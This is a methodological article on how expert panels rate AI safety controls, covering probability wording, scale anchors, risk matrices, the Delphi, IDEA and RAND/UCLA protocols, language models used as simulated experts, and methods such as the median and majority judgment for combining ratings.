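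These volunteers were mostly lay people interpreting somebody else's words, whereas an expert who rates a safeguard chooses the word. But expertise may not help much. Wintle and colleagues cite a finding that weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, vary just as much when the context changes. Institutions also define the same word differently. "Likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% to the IPCC and 60–90% to NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, and 55–80% to US intelligence. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that the literature consistently criticises the use of such terms without numbers. In a safety rating, "adequate" usually has no numerical range.

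### Choosing and describing the categories

Extra categories help only if raters can tell them apart. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can distinguish nine to twelve numerical levels of probability, although people asked for verbal terms produce only five or six. Raters may also leave much of a scale unused. In an analysis by Douglas Hubbard, who writes on measuring risk, 75% of the answers on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4, according to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). A scale used this way separates items little better than a two-point scale would, and one rater's move from 3 to 4 can change a ranking.

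Categories in the middle of a scale are the hardest to tell apart. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading company frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. They warned that raters might struggle to distinguish the six grades, especially in the middle. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in separating 25% from 50% on their own scale. The descriptions of these categories, called *anchors*, show why the middle is difficult.

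| Scale | Lower category | Next category up |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 25%: partially addressed, with sparse details | 50%: moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| Alaga and colleagues | D: partially satisfies the criterion; major areas for improvement; effort not in proportion to the stakes | C: satisfies the core of the criterion; notable areas for improvement; effort just short of proportionate |

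The rubric gives raters no test for deciding whether a gap is "major" or "notable". Each letter grade also describes three things at once, so no grade would fit a framework that reflects a serious effort but still has major gaps.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offer some evidence on middle categories. They asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, including how vulnerable groups such as AI users are to each. The experts met the study's standard for consensus 81% of the time when the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this gap is arithmetic, because the standard required more than 60% of answers to match the median, and when the median is the top category, at least half already do. Still, the gap is large and fits the warning from Alaga and colleagues.

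Better anchors describe facts that somebody can check. For misuse safeguards, "partial" might mean that the filter covers all public traffic but outside testers broke it within a day. "Adequate" might mean that it also covers contractors and staff, and that testers failed to break it in a month. Experts could still dispute whether a month is enough, but they would know what they were disputing. But precise anchors go out of date as attackers improve, and a company can build its safeguards only to pass the stated test.

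An anchor with several parts can also group outcomes that are not equally serious. In the severity scale used by Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The researchers concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Their scale also has no category for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts. This gap appeared when they raised the upper threshold after a pilot, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year.

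Organisers also have to decide what a rater should do when there isn't enough evidence. SaferAI gives 0% for anything a document doesn't mention, which is reasonable when rating documents. On a scale of effectiveness, the same rule would lead raters to confuse a missing document with a missing control, and Expert 5's "absent" for weight security may be this mistake. An "insufficient evidence" option lets raters distinguish the two.

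Saeri and colleagues had a related difficulty when they asked about harm to AI systems themselves. Their severity scale did not cover such harm, so they told experts to use the human rights column and adjust it. Several experts said they chose their ratings because they were uncertain about the question, not because they thought the risk was unimportant. The researchers left the item out of their main charts.

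An "insufficient evidence" option could reward secrecy, since a company that publishes nothing would avoid bad grades. Organisers can prevent this by publishing the number of such answers and, when a decision depends on the rating, treating those answers as a failure to show adequacy.

The standard can be absolute or relative. Alaga and colleagues wanted graders to judge whether a framework would keep risk acceptable, regardless of what other companies were doing. They accepted that the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until somebody could formally verify their safety. Every company might fail such a standard, and the grades would then not help anyone choose between them. Relative grades always produce a ranking, but they share a flaw with the relative risk standards that some developers use, because controls can get worse across the whole industry without any grade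 changing. Organisers who want both a judgement of adequacy and a ranking can ask for them separately.

### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a table with categories of probability along one side and categories of harm along the other. Each cell gives a priority, such as "low", "medium" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

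A risk matrix can put very different risks in the same cell. For example, suppose a matrix defines "medium" probability as 10–50% and "medium" harm as $10–100 million. A risk with an 11% chance of costing $11 million has an expected cost of $1.2 million, while one with a 49% chance of costing $99 million has an expected cost of $48.5 million. Both are rated medium for probability and harm, so they get the same priority.

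The matrix can also reverse a ranking. A 9% chance of losing $90 million has an expected cost of $8.1 million, but its probability counts as "low", so it ranks below the $1.2 million risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard produces such a reversal for two fuel-leak hazards.

Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for risks whose probability falls as their harm rises, because they can do worse than a random ranking. Suppose probability and harm each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix splits both at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if just one is above. Among risks whose probability and harm add up to 0.75, one with probability 0.4 and harm 0.35 is "low", and the product of the two is 0.14. One with probability 0.7 and harm 0.05 is "medium", but its product is 0.035. Every "low"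 risk in this group has a product above 0.125, and every "medium" risk has one below it. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a "low" and a "medium" risk wrong, while a random ranking would get half of them right on average. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since minor misuse is common and catastrophes are rare.

Ratings of controls have the same weakness, because residual risk is also a product. Suppose a company calls an inherent risk "high" if it is 2–10% a year and a control "partial" if it removes 40–70% of the risk. The residual risk can then be anywhere from 0.6% (2% × 0.3) to 6% (10% × 0.6) a year. If the company accepts 1% a year, the same two ratings can describe adequate controls or controls that leave six times the acceptable risk.

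One defence of risk matrices is that coarse categories suit coarse knowledge. This is better than the defence users often give, that no other approach is available (Wall 2011, *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*). An expert who cannot tell whether a monitoring system catches 50% or 70% of misbehaviour has no basis for writing down 62%. Budescu and colleagues endorse the principle that the precision of a message should match the precision of the evidence. Cox's figure of 10% also applies to randomly chosen pairs, and real risks may be much further apart. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood category stands for probabilities five times higher than the one below. Categories that wide can separate a remote risk from a common one even if nobody can estimate either precisely. Cox himself asks only that people use matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements involved.

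This defence justifies imprecise answers, but numerical ranges can be imprecise too. An expert can choose a range that reflects how much they know, such as "between 50% and 70%", and other people can calculate with it. Readers also notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges, the volunteers narrowed their own. Professionals may resist numbers at first. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose staff worried that figures would look scientifically calculated, but got used to them during an eight-year trial. Coarse categories are a sensible way to collect opinions when knowledge is poor, but averaging or multiplying their codes is unjustified because the distances between the categories are unknown.

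### Asking for a probability for every category

An expert can also divide 100% among the categories instead of choosing one. Two experts who would both choose "partial" for the same control could divide the 100% differently.

| | Absent | Weak | Partial | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Expert Y | 20% | 15% | 30% | 15% | 20% |

Expert X is fairly sure that the control is partial, while Expert Y is very unsure which category applies. X gives a 10% chance that the control is at least adequate, and Y gives 35%. These probabilities can be compared without assigning numbers to the categories. If the categories are coded 0 to 4, both experts have a mean of exactly 2, so the means would not show how their judgments differ.

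Saeri and colleagues used this format for severity. Experts spread 100 points over five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for each risk they knew about. The researchers argued that a single choice would hide experts' uncertainty, and their results support this. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers had the same mean severity, 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. But the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition, with overlapping margins of error. A reader who thinks a catastrophe is a thousand times worse than a severe harm can apply that weight to the published probabilities, but not to the mean alone.

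The study also came close to rating controls. When experts assumed that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to about 12%, which implies that these efforts would remove a little under half of the risk. But the researchers did not specify the measures, so the experts may have had quite different ones in mind.

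The format takes more effort, and it does not fix bad anchors. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs rather than real frequencies, and that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the 10% threshold. If the anchor for "adequate" is as vague as "satisfies the core aspects", an expert's 40% mixes doubt about the control with doubt about what the word means, and no result could show that the expert was wrong. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to separate these two doubts by defining the event precisely before giving a probability. If "adequate" means that outside testers attack the control for a month and fail, someone can run that test and check the 40% against the result.

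## Choosing the panel and collecting its ratings

Even with clear categories, ratings can be poor if the panel lacks the relevant knowledge or its members drift towards whoever speaks first. Organisers try to prevent this with an *elicitation protocol*, a fixed procedure for collecting expert judgements. Most protocols follow roughly the same order. Organisers select the experts, ask them to declare their interests and give them common evidence. The experts rate alone, see each other's ratings and reasons, and revise. The organisers then record any remaining disagreement.

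### Selecting experts and declaring interests

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, cites evidence that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor predictors of how well someone will estimate. The best predictor is past accuracy on similar questions, which organisers rarely know. The guide therefore advises inviting people who can understand the questions and making a special effort to recruit people with different backgrounds and specialisms. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 participants, although the studies they cite found only minor gains beyond 6 to 12.

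The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers a test of this advice. Forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work, some using only the internet and others also using language models. The forecasters included virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

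| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |

The virologists presumably knew the laboratory work best, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The superforecasters also wrongly expected language models to help. A panel on AI controls still needs specialists who know how safeguards can fail, but it should probably include other people too.

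Organisers also depend on who is willing to take part. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a SaferAI study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and nine accepted.

Conflicts of interest are a particular problem in rating AI controls, because the people who know a safeguard best often work for the company that built it. If they declare their employer, organisers can ask them for facts without letting them rate that company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that some of their 272 experts might work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argued that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only combined results limited the influence of any individual's interests. But these measures do little to reduce a bias that many experts share, and they prevent readers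 from checking for one. Organisers could keep the ratings anonymous and still publish separate averages for experts with and without a declared interest.

### The evidence file and the first rating

If one expert has read a company's security audit and another has not, their ratings may differ for that reason alone. Giving all experts the same evidence file prevents this, but it can introduce a bias called *anchoring*, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just seen. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor even on irrelevant figures in the background material. They recommend withholding this material until after the first round, so that experts begin with their own reasoning and sources.

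This advice is hard to follow for AI controls, because experts often cannot find the basic facts on their own. A reasonable compromise would be to give experts the control's design, coverage and test results at the start, and withhold the company's verdict and any earlier ratings until everyone has rated once.

The file also needs definitions. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion of SaferAI's risk models, one of the modellers reports that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. Hemming and colleagues suggest that at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, review the draft questions. Practice questions help experts get used to the format.

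The experts then rate alone. In an open meeting, the first number mentioned can anchor the rest, and junior members may defer to a famous colleague. Hemming and colleagues ask participants not to discuss the questions with each other before the first round, but let them consult anyone else.

### Delphi and IDEA

The *Delphi method*, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart throughout. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Each expert reads a briefing and submits an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, including the arguments of those furthest from the group. The experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until their answers converge. Because nobody knows who made an argument, a professor's reasoning carries no more authority than a junior engineer's.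 However, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and experts can question each other only through the facilitator.

The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation and does not aim for consensus. In the first step, experts investigate the question and privately give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Asking for the limits first keeps experts from anchoring on their own best guess. An analyst then converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence:

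lower limit = B − (B − L) × S ÷ C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S ÷ C

Here L, U and B are the expert's lowest value, highest value and best guess, C is the expert's confidence, and S is the common level, usually 80% or 90%. Suppose an expert guesses that a filter stops 60% of attacks, gives a range of 40–70%, and is 60% sure of that range. At a common level of 80%, the range widens to roughly 33–73%.

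In the second step, the experts see everyone's estimates under codenames and discuss them. A facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower and checks whether everyone has understood the question the same way. The experts then make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results, usually by averaging. The experts may recognise each other in the discussion despite the codenames, so status can have more influence than in a Delphi study. But because the final estimate is private, nobody has to change their mind, or refuse to, in front of the group.

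### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed another protocol in the 1980s for deciding when a medical procedure is worth doing. Clinical trials often do not cover the kinds of patients doctors see. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains how a panel fills this gap.

The organisers first review the research and write a detailed list of patient types. One entry describes a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a particular range of heart function and a low to moderate surgical risk. Working at home and without contacting one another, panellists rate the procedure for each entry from 1 (expected harms greatly outweigh benefits) to 9 (expected benefits greatly outweigh harms).

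The panellists then meet for one or two days under an experienced moderator. Each sees their own ratings beside the distribution of everyone's, and they mainly discuss their disagreements. They can also change the list or the definitions. Afterwards, they rate every entry again, without pressure to agree. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from differences caused by fatigue or misunderstanding.

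A median of 1–3 makes the procedure "inappropriate", 4–6 "uncertain" and 7–9 "appropriate", but if the panel disagrees, the verdict is "uncertain" whatever the median. *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* gives the default rule for a panel of eight to ten. The panel disagrees when at least three members rate the procedure 1–3 and at least three rate it 7–9. It agrees when no more than two members rate outside the three-point range that contains the median. These invented ratings of two controls show the effect of the rule.

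| | Nine ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control P | 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| Control Q | 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain, because of disagreement |

The rule stops a majority from hiding a substantial minority, but a one-point change in a single rating can change the result. If one panellist raised their rating of Control Q from 3 to 4, the panel would no longer count as disagreeing, and Q would become "appropriate" too. A rating of 5, the middle of the scale, is also ambiguous because it can mean that benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge.

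For AI controls, the detailed list may be the most useful part of the method. A panel could rate misuse safeguards separately for a novice using the public product and for a skilled attacker with a contractor's account. Two experts whose overall ratings conflict may agree on both cases.

### Does discussion improve accuracy?

Experts can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose five of them estimate that a filter stops 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90% of attacks, an average of 56%. If each moves halfway towards the average, the estimates become 38%, 48%, 58%, 63% and 73%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, but the average is still 56%. If the filter really stops 30%, the average is as wrong as before, but the panel looks more certain. The average improves only if the experts with the worst estimates move further than the others, or if everyone learns something new.

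Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen, from research in which adding a single discussion stage to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy. Some of them helped develop IDEA, so they are not neutral, but its developers tested it in a forecasting tournament, where the answers eventually became known.

They also give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one expert estimated 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their estimates, including the one who gave the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion clearly helped, but using the first-round median, which was at most 0.5, would also have avoided most of the error.

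When the true answer is unknown, researchers can see whether experts' estimates converge, but not whether they become more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz found that the spread of estimates among SaferAI's human cybersecurity experts fell by about a quarter between rounds. But panels that follow the same procedure can reach different answers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked two panels how likely attackers would be to develop malware successfully with help from language models of different abilities. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the two panels' estimates still differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points after two rounds, so at least one panel must have been substantially wrong, however much its own members agreed.

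Organisers should publish the first-round ratings as well as the final ones. Hemming and colleagues recommend showing each expert's final estimate beside the group average, and they exclude anyone who leaves after the first round. If the dissenters are the ones who leave, excluding them shrinks the spread of ratings and creates apparent agreement, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The record should include the dissenters' reasons too. Experts differ greatly in whether they give wider ranges when they are far from the group. In SaferAI's cyberattack study, the correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. A confident outlier may be careless or may know something the others do not, and readers need the reasons to judge which is more likely.

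Saeri and colleagues add that better evidence can in principle settle a disagreement about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, but not one about values, such as who should be responsible for it. A panel that records its views on a filter's effectiveness and on acceptable risk separately can tell whether more testing would help resolve a disagreement.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues applied the Delphi method to 24 AI risks in late 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. The researchers invited some experts directly, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited directly or after a nomination, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The final group of 272 came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

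Each expert chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. In September, they divided their 100 points among the five anchored levels of severity twice, once assuming that governments and companies continued their existing practices and once assuming pragmatic mitigations. In October and again in November, they saw charts of all the answers along with anonymous reasons, and could revise their ratings. 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. The survey filled in their previous answers automatically, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave a rating unchanged.

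The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing more was done. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The table shows four of the five risks they rated most severe, with reductions calculated from the published percentages.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | With pragmatic mitigations | Reduction |
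|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts how effective any particular mitigation would be, so the last column does not show whether a misuse filter would achieve more than an independent audit. They suggest a separate Delphi study to rate mitigations directly. They also warn that the highest risks may have fallen furthest in percentage points simply because they had more room to fall. Proportional reductions partly allow for this, and by that measure the experts seem most optimistic about reducing the risk from competition between developers.

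The choice of experts could also have raised the estimates. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and those who rate only their own specialism may be especially worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. A risk's rank can also change with who rates it and how the question is asked. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the whole list, but twentieth when experts who knew the subject rated its severity.

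### Language models as simulated experts

Detailed risk models need far more estimates than a human panel can readily supply. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks combine the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI links these factors to AI capabilities. An expert imagines a language model that can solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimates how likely a criminal group with access to it would be to complete one step of an attack. One ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of capability, so each expert must give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, which can take up to a month of part-time work.

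SaferAI's nine human experts followed the IDEA protocol for the ransomware model, with superforecasters leading the discussion. SaferAI also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and outlooks (an earlier study of safety cases had used 50 such characters). For each estimate, Claude broke the task into steps, considered the likely effect on the attack, checked the implications of its range and then answered. SaferAI used one round because a second had not improved the estimates much in initial experiments. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

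The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The human estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts also differed less from one another, and they sometimes expected a more capable AI to help attackers less than a weaker one.

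The gap between the panels' estimates of total risk could reverse a verdict on controls. If a company accepts a risk of 0.5% a year and a panel puts the inherent risk at 5%, the controls must remove 90% of it, but if the panel puts it at 0.5%, no controls are needed. Nobody knows which of SaferAI's panels was more accurate.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels further, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both models predicted the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. However, the models could see how other agents had scored, and nobody has a comparable list of results for most AI controls. In a rerun of the malware study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one of the two human panels by 5 points on average, much less than the panels differed from each other.

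The main objection to simulated panels is that their members are likely to make the same mistakes. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between characters fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five characters played by one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

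Using models from different companies helps but does not solve the problem. One question in the ransomware study was about the size of ransom payments. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000 when one does. Two panels of five simulated experts answered the question, one run on OpenAI's model and the other on Anthropic's. On each panel, four of the five started from $165,000, the product of the two figures, even though the question was about the payment itself.

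Human experts share errors too, as the virologists' predictions suggest, and simulated panels have the advantage of being cheap to rerun. Lorenz and Fritz found the ransom mistake by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question, and got estimates from GPT-5.1 within 6% of the human median. They might not have looked for the mistake without human answers to compare. Even a close match would not have proved the estimates right, because two methods can agree and both be wrong, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues concede. Language models also learn from what experts write, so they may repeat the experts' mistakes.

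## Combining ratings when every expert counts equally

Organisers must combine the final ratings into one result for each control objective. The simplest policy is to give every expert the same influence, but organisers still have to choose a method for combining the ratings, and different methods can give different verdicts. In the worked example, all three objectives have a median of 3 ("adequate"), but their means of 2.2, 2.6 and 2.2 are below that category.

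### Four ways to combine ratings

The *mean* is the average of the experts' category codes, so it depends on the arbitrary distances between the codes. The *median* is the middle rating after sorting and requires only that the categories have an order. The *mode* is the most common rating and does not require an order. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) therefore recommends the mode for unordered categories, such as names on a ballot, and the median for grades.

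If each expert has divided 100% probability among the categories, organisers can average the probabilities for each category. Expert X gave a 10% chance that a control was at least adequate and Expert Y gave 35%, so the average is 22.5%. This method doesn't require numerical codes for the categories, but it assumes that the experts mean the same thing by each category.

The next table shows how the combined rating for weight security changes if Expert 5 switches from "absent" to "strong". The last row treats each rating as a 100% probability for one category.

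| Method | Original result | After Expert 5's change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Median | Adequate | Adequate |
| Mode | Adequate | Tie between adequate and strong |
| Average distribution | 60% at least adequate | 80% at least adequate |

On a panel of five, one expert can move the mean by up to 0.8 points and any averaged probability by up to 20 percentage points. The median doesn't depend on how extreme a rating is, but it can jump when a panel is divided. If one of the three experts who rated detection "adequate" had chosen "weak", the median would have fallen two categories, while the mean would have fallen only from 2.2 to 1.8.

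Sports often use a compromise, dropping the highest and lowest ratings before averaging (Laraki, 2022, *Electoral reform*). In the worked example this gives 2.3, 2.7 and 2.3, but the results still depend on the codes. The choice of method matters less when raters agree. *RoPoLL* (2026), which tested panels of language models as judges, found a smaller gap between the mean and a method related to the median on the dataset where the judges' scores were most alike.

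### Majority judgment

*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) describes *majority judgment*, a voting method built on the median. Judges grade every competitor on a shared ordered scale, and each competitor receives the middle grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of judges is even. The result is always the highest grade that more than half of the judges gave or exceeded. A panel of four that splits evenly between "weak" and "adequate" therefore returns "weak", which is a sensible default for safety.

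When competitors have the same middle grade, the organisers remove one copy of that grade from each competitor and find the middle of the remaining grades. They repeat this until the middle grades differ. The three objectives in the worked example are tied at "adequate", so this rule applies to them.

| | A. Weight security | B. Misuse safeguards | C. Detection of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
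| Sorted ratings | 4, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| First middle grade | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B comes first because of the second grade, and C ranks above A because of the fourth. Recoding the categories cannot change this ranking, but a different tie rule can. If the organisers took the upper of two middle grades, A would rank above C. *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* describes a rule that subtracts the share of raters below the median from the share above it. Under that rule, A and B would tie at −20% and C would come last at −40%. The order of A and C depends too much on the tie rule to be published as a finding.

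Such ties are likely on short scales. When Balinski and Laraki tested the method at a wine competition in 2006, juries of up to five people chose from five grades, and 97% of their ratings fell into three of those grades.

### Why exaggeration gains less

Suppose Expert 5 privately thought weight security was "weak" but wrote "absent" to lower the result. The mean would fall from 2.4 to 2.2, but the median would stay at 3. Expert 4, who rated it "strong", cannot raise the median by exaggerating, because that rating is already above it. With the median, an expert who wants the final grade to be as close as possible to their own view can do no better than to report that view.

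Balinski and Laraki proved that the only grading rules with this property are those that always pick the same position in the sorted list, such as the second-highest grade or the middle one. They also asked which position leaves the least room for cheating. Their later article *Judge* calculates the worst-case probability that a randomly chosen judge, if bribed, could move the grade in the direction the briber wants. This probability is 100% for the mean. For the median of an odd panel of n judges it is (n + 1) ÷ 2n, which is 60% for five judges and approaches 50% for large panels. The statistician Francis Galton had made a similar case for the median in 1907, because he did not want to give "cranks" power "in proportion to their crankiness".

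Balinski and Laraki also applied majority judgment to the scores that nine judges gave the six leading men in a 2001 figure skating event. No judge could have changed the first two places by altering their own scores. Seven of the nine could have changed the order from third place down to one they preferred, so the method reduces manipulation but doesn't eliminate it.

Experts with more complicated aims may still gain from a false rating. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) shows that on a panel of n experts, where n is odd, an expert must know at least (n + 1) ÷ 2 of the other ratings to manipulate the median safely. On a panel of five, that is three of the other four. This is hard in a secret ballot but easier in a Delphi or IDEA study, where experts see the earlier ratings before giving their final ones.

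Averaged probabilities reward exaggeration, as mean ratings do. If four experts give a control a 40% chance of being adequate and the fifth believes the chance is 60%, the average of their honest answers is 44%, but the fifth can raise it to 52% by claiming to be certain that the control is adequate. The median is 40% either way. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) studies how to combine probabilities over ordered categories when experts may exaggerate like this.

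### Objections from voting theory

The best-known objection to majority judgment is that it can elect a candidate whom almost every voter rated below a rival. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, gives an example with 101 voters and grades out of 20. Fifty voters give candidate A 20 and candidate B 11, fifty give A 9 and B 0, and one gives A 9 and B 10. B wins with a median of 10 to A's 9, although 100 of the 101 voters rated A higher. A would have won easily if the grades had been averaged using the mean.

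Balinski and Laraki reply that a majority should decide what grade each candidate deserves, and that such examples are highly artificial. Laraki adds that majority votes between pairs of candidates have a worse flaw. Candidate A can have more top grades and fewer bottom grades than B, yet lose because 60% of voters narrowly or strongly prefer B.

Another objection is the *no-show paradox*, in which adding a voter who prefers the winning option makes that option lose. Balinski and Laraki give an example in which seven judges put A ahead by a median of 15 to 14. An eighth judge then gives A 6 and B 4, and B wins by 13 to 12. They argue that this is very rare in large electorates and cannot happen in a small jury because every judge must take part. Panels that rate AI controls often do not meet that condition, since experts drop out between rounds or rate only the subjects they know. Using three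 grades would avoid the paradox, according to *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, but would also discard much of what the experts know.

Laslier also points out that the argument about honesty applies to grading one candidate but not to choosing among several. If two companies have the same median, an expert who favours one has a reason to raise its grade and lower the other's. Balinski and Laraki accept that no ranking method fully removes this incentive.

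These objections are stronger against rankings of companies than against verdicts on a single control, where the median is easiest to defend. But Laslier's broader objection, that the method can disregard half of the population, matters for single controls too. If three of five experts say "adequate", the median is the same whether the other two say "partial" or "absent", even though those two may be the only ones who know about a gap in the control's coverage.

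### Reporting the spread

One panel of five experts could rate a control 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and another could rate it 0, 0, 2, 4, 4. Both sets of ratings have a mean and a median of 2. Suppose the inherent risk is 2% a year, the company accepts 1.2%, and a control rated 2 ("partial") removes half of the risk. The first panel agrees that the residual risk is 1%, so the control is good enough. On the second panel, two experts think the control does nothing and two think it removes practically all of the risk. If every expert is equally credible, there is a 40% chance that the residual risk is 2%, well above the limit. The company should find out who is right before relying on the control, and an inspection might settle the disagreement quickly.

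The standard deviation is 0 for the first panel and about 1.8 for the second, but like the mean, it depends on the category codes. Publishing the number of experts who chose each category is better because it takes little space and requires no assumptions about the distances between categories. In the worked example, three experts rated detection "adequate", two rated it "weak" and nobody chose "partial". A gap in the middle suggests that the two groups disagree about a fact, such as which internal systems the monitoring covers.

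Averaging distributions can also hide whether the experts are unsure or divided. The average is 50% "weak" and 50% "adequate" if every expert is torn equally between the two ratings, but also if half of the experts are certain of "weak" and the rest are certain of "adequate". Readers need the individual distributions to distinguish these cases.

### Consensus thresholds

Many panels declare consensus once agreement passes some percentage. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus this way, mostly with a cut-off of 70%, 75% or 80%. One review covered by *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found cut-offs from 20% to 100%, and another found 11 statistical definitions of consensus.

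There is no theoretical reason to set the consensus cut-off at 75% rather than 70%, and a small change in the cut-off can reverse the result. In the worked example, exactly 60% of the experts rated each objective "adequate" or better. All three objectives would therefore reach consensus if the rule required at least 60%, but none would if it required more than 60%. On a panel of five, cut-offs of 70%, 75% and 80% are equivalent, because each requires four experts.

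The length of the scale also matters. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment with a 75% cut-off in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least. The researchers had counted different numbers of scale points as agreement, so part of the difference came from how they defined it. Announcing the level of agreement can also increase it. In another experiment, participants were more likely to move towards the group when they learned that agreement was above 75%.

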